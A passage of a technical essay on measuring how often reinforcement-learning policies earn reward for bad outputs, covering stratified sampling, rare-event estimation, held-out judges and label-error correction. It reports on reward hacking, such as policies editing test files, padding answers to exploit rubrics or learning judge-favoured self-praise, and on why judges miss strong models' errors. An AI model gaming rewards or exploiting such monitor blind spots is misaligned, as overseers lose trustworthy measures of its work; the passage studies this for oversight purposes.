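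The effective sample size doesn't measure precision, however. The best split in the two-group example has an effective sample size of 775, but it is as precise as 2,560 uniform labels. The formula uses only the weights, so it accounts for the precision lost by making them unequal but not the precision gained by placing labels where the outcomes vary most. Dobi and colleagues offer a rough planning formula that replaces the number of labels with the effective sample size. For their own simulation, it predicts an interval about 50% wider at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but the interval was much narrower. When they made the simulated score worse at separating violations from acceptable content, the interval widened by 27% and then 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% and the effective sample size hardly changed. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the rate of violations in the sample.

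Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, the weighted samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. Pinterest typically labels 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 items a day in these areas, enough to detect week-to-week changes of 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.0% of the average level. The real levels are confidential and the paper doesn't report how much the production intervals narrowed, so outsiders can't check how many labels the method saved. When Pinterest updated the scoring model, it ran the old and new scores side by side and found that mainly the width of the intervals changed. In many policy areas, labeling decisions and shifts in the mix of content caused more of the daily swings than sampling error did, and more labels don't reduce the swings from those two sources.

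### From platform views to training passes

An audit of passes resembles this problem. The log records every pass, most passes are good, and software can score all of them, while careful labels are expensive. A policy often writes the same program many times, so the developer can treat each distinct program for a given prompt as one item and the number of times it earned reward as its views. One label then covers every copy, and the Pinterest formula estimates the bad share of passes. If the developer stores each label's weight, the same sample can also give separate estimates by type of prompt or stage of training, as Pinterest's does by country and age of content.

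A risk score is harder to get in training than at Pinterest, which has models built to spot violations. In training, every pass has already satisfied the gate, so the gate's verdict can't rank them. One possible source is a small audit of the untrained model, like Zhang's, which predicted fairly well which tasks would produce suspects. Sampling separately from the tasks that the audit marked as leaky and from the rest would roughly halve the labels needed to estimate the share of suspects. If the gate returns a probability, the developer could also rank outputs by how narrowly they passed.

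A score that works early in training may stop working later. Training rewards bad outputs that the gate misses, and a score that tends to miss the same kinds of outputs, such as one from a smaller model in the same family, will rate them as safe. Inverse weighting still prevents bias, but more of the bad passes then have large weights, so the estimates become as erratic as those from the 950/50 split.

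Pinterest's smallest budget, 10,000 labels a day, is also far more than most developers can ask of human experts. With 1,000 labels for a whole run, the estimate can depend on one or two bad passes that looked safe. Pinterest's approximate normal intervals are unreliable at such low counts, so the developer should report an exact bound for the safe-looking group alongside the estimate.

### Outputs too rare to appear in the log

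Weighted sampling can only choose among outputs the policy has already produced. If one output in ten million is bad, a log of 150,000 passes probably contains none. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate such low probabilities in small transformer models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction, using tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each method only 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

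Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. They drew inputs from an altered distribution in which the token appeared more often, and gave each hit a weight of p/q, where p is the input's probability under the original distribution and q its probability under the altered one. This is the same inverse weighting, applied to generating examples instead of choosing them from a log. They point out that importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behavior, so it is at least as hard as searching for failures to train against. They also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating to the tail, which needs no examples of the failure but was less accurate.

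*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* extends the work on internal values. Its method estimates the probability of a rare event through intermediate levels, so a one-in-a-billion probability could become, for example, the product of nine one-in-ten steps. It returns an estimate of zero less often than searches over inputs, which often found no trigger. It performed best overall when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

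These experiments vary the input and make the model's output deterministic. In reinforcement learning, the prompt is given and the policy samples its outputs at random. Two other 2026 papers address this case.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the model to fail more often, samples from the copy, and weights each failure by p/q, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. It keeps the training signal separate from the test for the event. For example, if the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the signal might reward only the delete command.

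The copy has to fail in the same variety of ways as the original model. Suppose a policy can fail in two ways, each with a probability of five in a billion, and the copy produces one in half of its outputs and the other in one of every million. Nearly every sample of 128 contains only the common failure. Each failure in the sample has the same weight, so the estimate looks stable, but it is half the true value. If the other failure does turn up, its weight makes the estimate about 4,000 times too high. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original model at every token, but they acknowledge that you can't tell from the weights in a sample whether the copy misses some failures altogether.

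Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, down to one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. These figures are for the smaller model, and the event was three given words appearing in a set order within ten tokens. The sample counts are the numbers needed to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed from the copy | Total computing cost, including training the copy |
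|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher than plain sampling |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times higher |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times lower |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times lower |

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and redistribute the sampling effort among partial outputs. Suppose there are 100 partial outputs, each weighted 0.01, and four look likely to fail at a checkpoint. The method might replace the 100 with 50 continuations drawn from those four, each weighted 0.04/50, and 50 drawn from the other 96, each weighted 0.96/50. It repeats this at later checkpoints, then estimates the failure rate as the total weight of the finished outputs that fail. Because every group keeps its total weight, the estimate is unbiased however the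 method groups the outputs.

The grouping affects precision. In a test on a small story-writing model, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000. Grouping partial stories by the model's internal representations, then switching to a toxicity score, gave the same precision as up to about twice as many plain samples. Using the toxicity score from the start matched only 0.38 times as many, and random grouping 0.18 times as many. The reference probability came from about a million plain samples, which at that rate contain only about 13 toxic stories, so the small errors that Liu and colleagues report against it are weak evidence of accuracy.

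### Recognizing the rare event

All of these methods need a test that detects the event, but a bad pass is by definition one that the gate missed. In the median example, a single unsorted list would expose the programs that don't sort, but a developer who had thought of that test would normally add it to the gate. The methods are more useful for known exploits that a developer wants to measure without penalizing, perhaps because a penalty might teach the policy to hide them. For example, a program can detect when the policy edits the file that tests the result. The developer could estimate how often an early checkpoint does this and passes the gate, before any case appears in the log. Dividing that estimate by the pass rate gives the exploit's contribution to the bad share.

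Wu and Hilton suggest defining an event such as "writes buggy code" as a particular verdict from a stronger model. This makes the event recognizable, but the estimate then measures how often the stronger model reports a bug. When real bugs are very rare, most of these reports could be false alarms, and reweighting doesn't remove them.

Auditors could supply the verdicts instead, but they would have a lot of labeling to do. For the basic version of their test, in which a single given word appears, Yang and colleagues trained each copy on 38,400 outputs and ran the event test on every one, using the results to keep the weights even among the failures. Liu and colleagues' method would suit an audit better because grouping by internal representations needs no verdicts until the outputs are complete, so auditors would label only the finished ones. If they later revised the rules for what counts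 as bad, as Zhang did several times, the developer could relabel the same outputs and keep the weights. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, the two methods that steer the model toward failures underestimated the new probability by around 60%, while the versions that grouped stories by internal representations stayed within about 2% of the reference.

Both methods estimate a probability for one prompt and one fixed version of the model, whereas a training run may use thousands of prompts and changes the model at every step. Also, in most measurements so far, more than 1% of passes were bad. At such rates, training a copy of the model takes far more compute than it saves, and an estimate within a factor of ten is too loose to be useful. Stratified sampling from the log is usually the better choice, because the outputs are already there and labeling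 is the main expense.

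## Can a stronger judge kept out of training replace human auditors?

Expert labels are the main cost of an audit, and a language model can grade thousands of passes in the time an expert needs for a few. A *held-out judge* is a model, normally stronger than the gate, that scores outputs only for measurement, never for reward. The developer runs it on the outputs the gate scored and counts those that the gate passed but the judge rejects. In the median example, the judge would reject a program that passed all three tests but never sorts the list.

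*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this design for models that handle images and text. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, runs only at evaluation time. Among other things, the paper measures how often the judge finds a hack in outputs that the training reward scores above the model's answers from before reinforcement learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a gate with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps.

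Suppose the judge rejects a fraction d of the bad passes and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the good ones. If q is the bad share, the judge rejects a fraction

a = qd + (1 − q)f

of all passes. A perfect judge has d = 1 and f = 0, so a equals q. Gold labels on a small sample can correct for both kinds of error, but how well this works depends on how large the errors are.

### Errors that the gate and the judge share

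Bad passes are the bad outputs that the gate missed, so d is the judge's detection rate on those outputs, which can be much lower than its detection rate on bad outputs in general. Suppose the gate misses 20% of bad outputs and the judge misses 10%. If their errors have correlation ρ, both miss a fraction 0.2 × 0.1 + ρ√(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.12ρ of the bad outputs. Dividing by 0.2 gives the share of bad passes that the judge also misses, 0.1 + 0.6ρ.

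| Correlation between errors | Where a correlation of this size occurs | Bad passes that the judge also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | independent errors | 10% |
| 0.07 | a frontier model and a small open-weight model | 14% |
| 0.42 | two frontier models from different developers | 35% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on average | 44% |

The correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models picked the better answer in 400 pairs with a known right choice. The correlations cover mistakes in either direction on pairs of answers, so they are only a rough guide to how a gate and a judge would err on the same program. Still, they suggest that a frontier judge catches most of what a small gate misses, and much less of what another frontier model misses.

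The usual advice is to take the judge from a different model family, but a different developer is only weak evidence that the judge will make different errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges are less biased when they resemble the judged model less. But it finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different developers were about as correlated with one another (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40).

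A judge might also be more lenient toward a policy from its own model family. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and records whether agents take them, tested this with a Claude judge and a GPT judge on 1,258 runs. It measured the difference between the two judges on agents from neither family, then how much that difference changed on agents from each judge's own family. The changes were −0.8 and +2.5 percentage points, and both 95% intervals included zero. But planted shortcuts are easy to recognize, so this is weak evidence about errors that a judge can barely detect.

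### When the judge's verdicts reach the reward

A held-out judge has weaknesses, but training doesn't push the policy toward them until the judge's verdicts start to influence the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show what happens then by giving a judge a known weakness. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on instruction following and medical questions, with a larger model grading its answers, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The onset of this behavior ranged from step 68 to step 478.

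On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. Some of the hacked models, however, lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that another language model judges. The researchers suspect that the learned habits happened to raise that judge's scores too. If so, keeping a judge out of training does not always prevent it from rewarding the same habits.

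A developer can make a judge unreliable as a measure without adding it to the reward. Suppose 7% of passes are bad and the judge catches 80% of them. The developer reads the rejections and repairs the gate so that it rejects all of these outputs too. The judge now finds almost nothing wrong, although about 1.5% of the remaining passes are bad. The repair was worth making, but the developer needs someone else to measure the result. Choosing the checkpoint with the judge's best score has a similar but milder effect, because it favors checkpoints that the judge overrates.

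### Three frontier judges over four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three held-out judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to study gates that grade answers against a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak gate, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong gate, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the gate and all three judges graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts, using the same rubric and instructions.

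Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject on whether an answer met a criterion. They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall separately for "met" and "not met" verdicts, then averages the two results.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak gate) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong gate) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
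| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| "Not met" only if all three judges agree | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel is closer to the experts than the weak gate is, but no closer than the strong gate, so this comparison gives little reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with the strong gate. The panel may still have an advantage on the trained policy's answers, because training against a gate favors answers that the gate overrates. The comparison doesn't test this, because the graded answers came from GPT-4 models and Mahmoud and colleagues did not collect expert labels on the trained policy's answers.

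The next table gives their exploitation rate, the weighted fraction of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject.

| Subject | Weak gate | Strong gate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak gate, the gate's reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and leveled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical prompts, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points. Results on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and a different grader, gave some outside support. The policy's HealthBench score under the weak gate rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. Under the strong gate, it reached 0.316 by the end.

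Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the gate gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different claim. The weak gate made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The list contains only errors that the panel found, so it can't show whether the judges make the same mistakes elsewhere.

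### What these percentages do and don't measure

None of these figures is the bad share. The table that Mahmoud and colleagues used to choose their gates gives "false-positive rates" as shares of all judgments, as the 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B showed. For GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, it lists 82.9% agreement with the panel's majority, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. Calculating the bad share from these figures requires the share of criteria that the answers met. The panel gave the untrained policy a weighted score of about 25% on medical test prompts, so 30% is a plausible figure for illustration. The gate would then credit 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of all criteria. Its miss rate would be 10.3/70, or 15%, and the bad share of its credits would be 10.3/33.5, or 31%. For the strong gate, the same assumption gives a miss rate of 7% and a bad share of 15%.

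The exploitation rate correctly divides by credits, but it counts only new ones. Suppose the gate credits 100 criteria at a checkpoint, 80 of which it had credited before. If 20% of those 80 credits and 65% of the 20 new ones are wrong, the exploitation rate is 65%, but only 29 of the 100 credits are wrong.

New credits also tend to go to borderline criteria, because the policy writes a fresh answer at every checkpoint and a borderline criterion can gain and lose credit repeatedly while a solid one keeps it. Suppose a policy has stopped changing. It always meets 60 criteria, and the gate wrongly credits each of another 40 about half the time. Each checkpoint then has 60 right credits and about 20 wrong ones, for a bad share of about 25%. All of the new credits are wrong, so the exploitation rate is 100%. Real runs are less extreme, but a high exploitation rate late in training doesn't prove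 that the policy is still learning to exploit the gate.

Calculating the bad share of all credits would have required no extra judge calls, because each judge grades every criterion of an answer in one call. The exploitation rate better shows what training has recently added.

### Do three rejections make a lower bound?

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds on the true rate of wrong credits, because they count a credit as wrong only if all three judges reject it. Requiring unanimity does lower the count, but the result is a lower bound only if the panel seldom rejects correct credits.

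The formula for a makes the condition precise. Let d be the chance that all three judges reject a wrong credit, and f the chance that they all reject a right one. The measured rate is below the true rate q when

q > f/(f + 1 − d).

If d is 90% and f is 5%, the measured rate is too low only when the true rate exceeds one third. On these assumptions, a measured rate of 65% corresponds to a true rate of 71%, so the weak gate's figures would be too low. But a measured rate of 15% corresponds to a true rate of 12%, so the strong gate's figure would be too high. The comparison with experts doesn't reveal d or f, because macro-F1 combines the two kinds of error, and unanimity did not improve on the single judges in that comparison. The claim that the measured rates are too low is plausible for the weak gate but unproven for the strong one. The large difference between the gates doesn't depend on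 this claim.

Three judges who err independently would rarely all reject a correct credit, but judges often err together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Under the same design effect that applies to several labels from one prompt, nine judges give as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong in 51 of 1,000 cases. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may reflect debatable answers, and most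 of the models are now old.

Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found that their errors were more dependent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of the pairs on average, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right less often than that of the three strongest models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). A second judge is worth adding because it makes different errors, but not if it outvotes a better one.

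OpenAI developed both gates and one of the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, GPT-5.4. If all three models tend to apply criteria leniently, GPT-5.4 will accept some of the gates' wrong credits, and under the unanimity rule its vote alone removes them from the count.

### The same judges without the rubric

A judge given the gate's criteria can find only the gate's errors in applying them. If a developer told a judge that the median function "must return the middle element of the list", the judge could approve a program that never sorts, because the instruction, like the tests, doesn't require sorting.

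Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps by showing the panel answers to 500 prompts from both the untrained model and the policy trained with the strong medical gate. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric and the untrained one on 78.4% without it. The paper's own counts, which leave out ties, are 86% and 82% of 432 prompts. On 304 of those 432, the judges picked the trained model with the rubric and the untrained one without it.

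The judges without the rubric rated the answers on several qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6 with training, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubric helps explain these changes, because about 90% of its weight rewards an answer for containing something and only 9% penalizes errors or unwanted content.

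Even without the rubric, the judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This favors the untrained model's style, and different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. On HealthBench, where the rubrics penalize errors more, the judges preferred the untrained model only 57% of the time. Still, the same three models reached opposite verdicts depending on whether they used the rubric, so a developer should have the judge score outputs both ways, under the gate's criteria to see how badly the gate applies them and on the task itself to see what the criteria leave out.

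### A signal that needs no judge

Three frontier judges at every checkpoint are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is the average difference

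Δ = (log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with it).

Δ is normally negative because the policy saw the rubric when it wrote the answers. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it knows the criteria. With the weak gates, Δ rose, peaked partway through training, and then leveled off or fell. Within each of the four runs, Δ's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The gate's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning that the panel's score had peaked.

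This signal helps a developer decide when to stop, but it doesn't count or identify bad passes. Wan and colleagues make the general point that such signals describe the model itself and relate only indirectly to how well it does the task. Here the link depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the same panel and rubric, so if the rubric rewards padding, the gap can close while the answers get worse. The method also needs a gate with written criteria that the policy can read and follow. The evidence comes from six runs, each with a single random seed.

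### Errors that strong models make

In most of these studies, a frontier judge reads the work of a much weaker policy. Developers who train frontier models have no judge much stronger than the policy, and a July 2026 test by Zhang suggests that the gap matters. Zhang first gave two frontier models a mix of correct programs and confirmed wrong ones that the leaky tests had rewarded in training. The models read the code without running it. Their scores are AUCs, the chance that a judge rates a random bad program as worse than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 on programs from each of two small policies, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 and 0.89.

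Then Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another frontier model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judge their own programs. Some were correct, and others were false positives, meaning incorrect programs that had passed the weak tests. The AUC was 0.617 for DeepSeek and 0.639 for MiMo, compared with 0.894 and 0.786 on programs by a small policy.

To see how such a drop affects an estimate, suppose the judge's scores for good and bad programs follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good programs.

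| Programs that DeepSeek reads | AUC | Bad programs caught | Passes rejected if 7% are bad | Passes rejected if none are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a small policy | 0.894 | 55% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Its own | 0.617 | 11% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

With the lower AUC, a bad share of 7% looks almost the same as a bad share of zero.

Zhang's data don't support the obvious explanation, that a model can't see its own mistakes. Each model judged its own programs and the other's, and all four combinations scored between 0.59 and 0.64. On DeepSeek's programs, DeepSeek's and MiMo's scores as judges differed by 0.025, with an interval that included zero. Both models found the errors hard to spot, whichever had written the program. Zhang also labeled some programs as the judge's own work, truthfully or not, and found no sign that either judge favored programs with that label.

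Zhang calls the test exploratory. It covers two models on short Python tasks, and the frontier models' programs differ from the small policy's in more than the strength of the model that wrote them. About four fifths of the frontier models' false positives had no correct program for the same task to compare them with. Even the weak scores may therefore reflect which tasks tend to go wrong rather than which programs are wrong.

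*Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly found that models rejected wrong answers substantially less often when the answers came from stronger generators. This held in three subject areas and for nearly all of the models doing the checking. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which a checker can notice, while strong ones build a consistent argument on top of an early mistake, such as a missed case.

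*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers more optimistic evidence. Three models wrote solutions to difficult math problems, human annotators marked each step as right or wrong, and each model then checked its own steps. Each model consistently checked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which suggests that a judge may not need to be stronger than the policy. But this is a weak test, because if 70% of the steps are right, a checker that approves everything already agrees with the annotators on 70% of steps. A checker that agrees on 80% and never marks a right step as wrong has caught only a third of the wrong steps.

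### When a judge is good enough

Whether a stronger judge can replace human auditors depends on how large the bad share is and what decision rests on it. The panel's errors hardly affect the conclusion that GPT-4o-mini was a poor gate, since no plausible correction would reduce 65% to a small number. For a good gate, even a few false alarms can make up most of the estimate. If 0.5% of passes are bad, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of good passes will reject 2.4% of all passes, and about four fifths of those rejections will be mistakes.

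A judge doesn't have to be perfect to replace human auditors, because people make mistakes too. The raters in Uesato and colleagues' study agreed on only a quarter of the solutions that either of them had flagged. But if the judge and the gate are both language models, they may share errors, and the judge's average agreement with experts doesn't show this, even if it matches the experts' agreement with each other. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss the errors that its own generator tends to make. The developer therefore has to test the judge on the generator's own errors, rather than on planted mistakes or another model's output.

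That test needs gold labels on passes from the current policy, including passes the judge approved, because those contain any bad outputs that both the gate and the judge missed. If experts check 300 random approvals and find nothing wrong, at most about 1% of the judge's approvals are bad, with 95% confidence. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. A judge can reduce the number of gold labels needed, but Zhang cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce it by more than half.

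When no stronger judge exists, Zhang suggests combining readers that make different mistakes, including people, and replacing judgment with checks that a machine can repeat. For code, a developer could accept a rejection only if the judge supplies an input on which the program gives the wrong result. For example, running the unsorted median function on 3, 1, 2 proves that it is wrong, regardless of how reliable the judge is. This would remove most false alarms, except when the judge is wrong about the expected result. An approval can't be proved the same way, because a judge that finds no failing input may have missed one, so experts' time is best spent checking approvals.

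## How far do wrong reference labels distort the estimate, and can this be corrected?

Experts mislabel some passes, as held-out judges do, so the formula for the share of passes that a judge rejects applies to any labeler. With r for the labeler's *recall*, the chance that it calls a bad pass bad, f for its *false-alarm rate*, the chance that it calls a good pass bad, and q for the bad share, the audit reports

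a = rq + f(1 − q).

Suppose 1% of passes are bad, and the labeler has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Among 10,000 passes, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The labeler is right about 98% of the passes, but the estimated bad share is 2.9%, nearly three times the true share.

| True bad share | Share the audit reports | Flagged passes that are actually good |
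|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 7% | 8.2% | 23% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 5% |

The relative error of the estimate is (a − q)/q = f/q − (1 − r + f). Missed bad passes can lower the estimate by at most a fraction 1 − r, here 10%, but false alarms can raise it without limit, because f/q grows as bad passes become rarer. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%. With 90% recall, the estimate is about 90% too high, and roughly half of the flagged items are false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel when q = f/(1 − r + f), which is about 17% for the labeler in the table. The estimate is too high when q is below this value and too low when q is above it.

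A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic for trained people. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers had a lower false-alarm rate than a single reviewer, by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so single reviewers' rates on those test items must have been at least that high. If three labelers each wrongly flag 2% of good passes and err independently, their majority wrongly flags about 0.12%. But voting doesn't remove errors caused by a mistake in the written rules, because that mistake affects all three labelers.

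### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the formula for q gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

q = (a − f)/(r − f).

In the example, (2.88% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) gives the true share of 1%. METR makes the same correction, with f = 32% and r = 100%, when it divides by the 68% acceptance rate for known-good patches.

The correction needs a value for f, which the developer has to estimate. Suppose the labeler gets 200 passes known to be good. It should wrongly flag four of them on average, but two or six would be unsurprising:

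| Known-good passes flagged, of 200 | Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected bad share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 3.0% | −0.1% |

The standard error of the estimated false-alarm rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/200), or 0.99 percentage points. Dividing by r − f gives an error of about 1.1 points in the corrected bad share, which is larger than the share itself. Labeling more passes with the same labeler doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the 200 known-good passes.

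*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that combines the uncertainty in a, r and f. The method adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each of the counts behind r and f, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. Suppose the labeler flags 2.88% of 20,000 passes, wrongly flags four of 200 known-good passes, and misses 20 of 200 known-bad ones. The 95% interval for the bad share then runs from 0 to 2.8%.

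Errors in recall matter much less than errors in the false-alarm rate. If the developer thinks recall is 70% when it is 90%, the corrected share is 1.3% instead of 1.0%. If the developer thinks the false-alarm rate is 1.5% when it is 2%, the corrected share is 1.6%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when an estimate relies on assumed error rates, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate biases it (1 − q)/q times as much as an equal mistake in recall, where q is the bad share. At a bad share of 1%, that is 99 times as much.

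Calibration labels should therefore go mostly to good passes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the best ratio of bad to good examples as q√(r(1 − r)) to (1 − q)√(f(1 − f)). In the example, that is one bad pass for every 46 good ones, which is not far from the mix in a random sample of passes. Calibrating on such a sample would take about 16,000 gold labels to estimate the 1% bad share to within a quarter of its value, whereas estimating it directly from gold labels takes 6,100.

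Known-good passes also have to resemble the policy's own good passes. Dobi and colleagues report that false alarms at Pinterest are typically borderline cases and rarely harmless content, so a calibration set of obviously good items would make the estimate of f too low. They publish uncorrected figures unless the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or the gap between the model's labels and people's approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. By the first criterion, an audit result of 2.9% with a false-alarm rate of 2% needs correcting.

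### Correcting the average gap

The *difference estimator* corrects the judge's rate of bad outputs without estimating r and f separately. A judge labels a large number of passes, and experts give gold labels to a small random sample of them. The developer takes the judge's rate over all the passes and subtracts the difference between the judge's rate and the experts' rate on the small sample. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a framework Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this estimator.

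Suppose the judge flags 420 of 20,000 passes, or 2.1%. Experts label 500 of the passes. In that sample, the judge flags three passes that the experts call good and approves two that they call bad. This is a net excess of one flag in 500, or 0.2%, so the corrected estimate is 2.1% − 0.2% = 1.9%.

The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is terrible, because the 500 passes are a random sample and so have the same average gap as the whole set. The judge's quality affects only the precision. For each gold-labeled pass, let D be the judge's verdict minus the experts', with 1 for bad and 0 for good. D is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. If they disagree on a fraction e of passes, the variance of D is e minus the square of its average, which is close to e when e is small. With n gold labels, N judge labels and a judge that flags a fraction a of passes, the variance of the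 estimate is about

a(1 − a)/N + e/n.

Suppose the true bad share is 2%, the judge disagrees with the experts on 1% of passes, and its errors are evenly split between misses and false alarms. An estimate that combines 500 gold labels with 20,000 judge labels has a standard error of √(0.0196/20,000 + 0.01/500), or 0.46 points. The 500 gold labels alone would give √(0.0196/500), or 0.63 points. Adding the judge labels therefore gives the precision of about 930 gold labels, even though the judge misses a quarter of the bad passes.

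With plentiful judge labels, the first term is close to zero, so the comparison is between e/n and q(1 − q)/n. When the bad share is small, the judge therefore helps only if it disagrees with the experts less often than bad outputs occur. If it disagreed on 2% of passes in this example, the standard error would be 0.64 points, no better than with gold labels alone. At 3% it would be 0.78 points, and the judge would make the estimate worse. Such a judge would be right 97% of the time, less often than one that approved every pass, which would be right 98% of the time.

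This problem has a partial remedy. The developer can weight the judge's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = gold bad share in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all passes − judge's rate on the sample).

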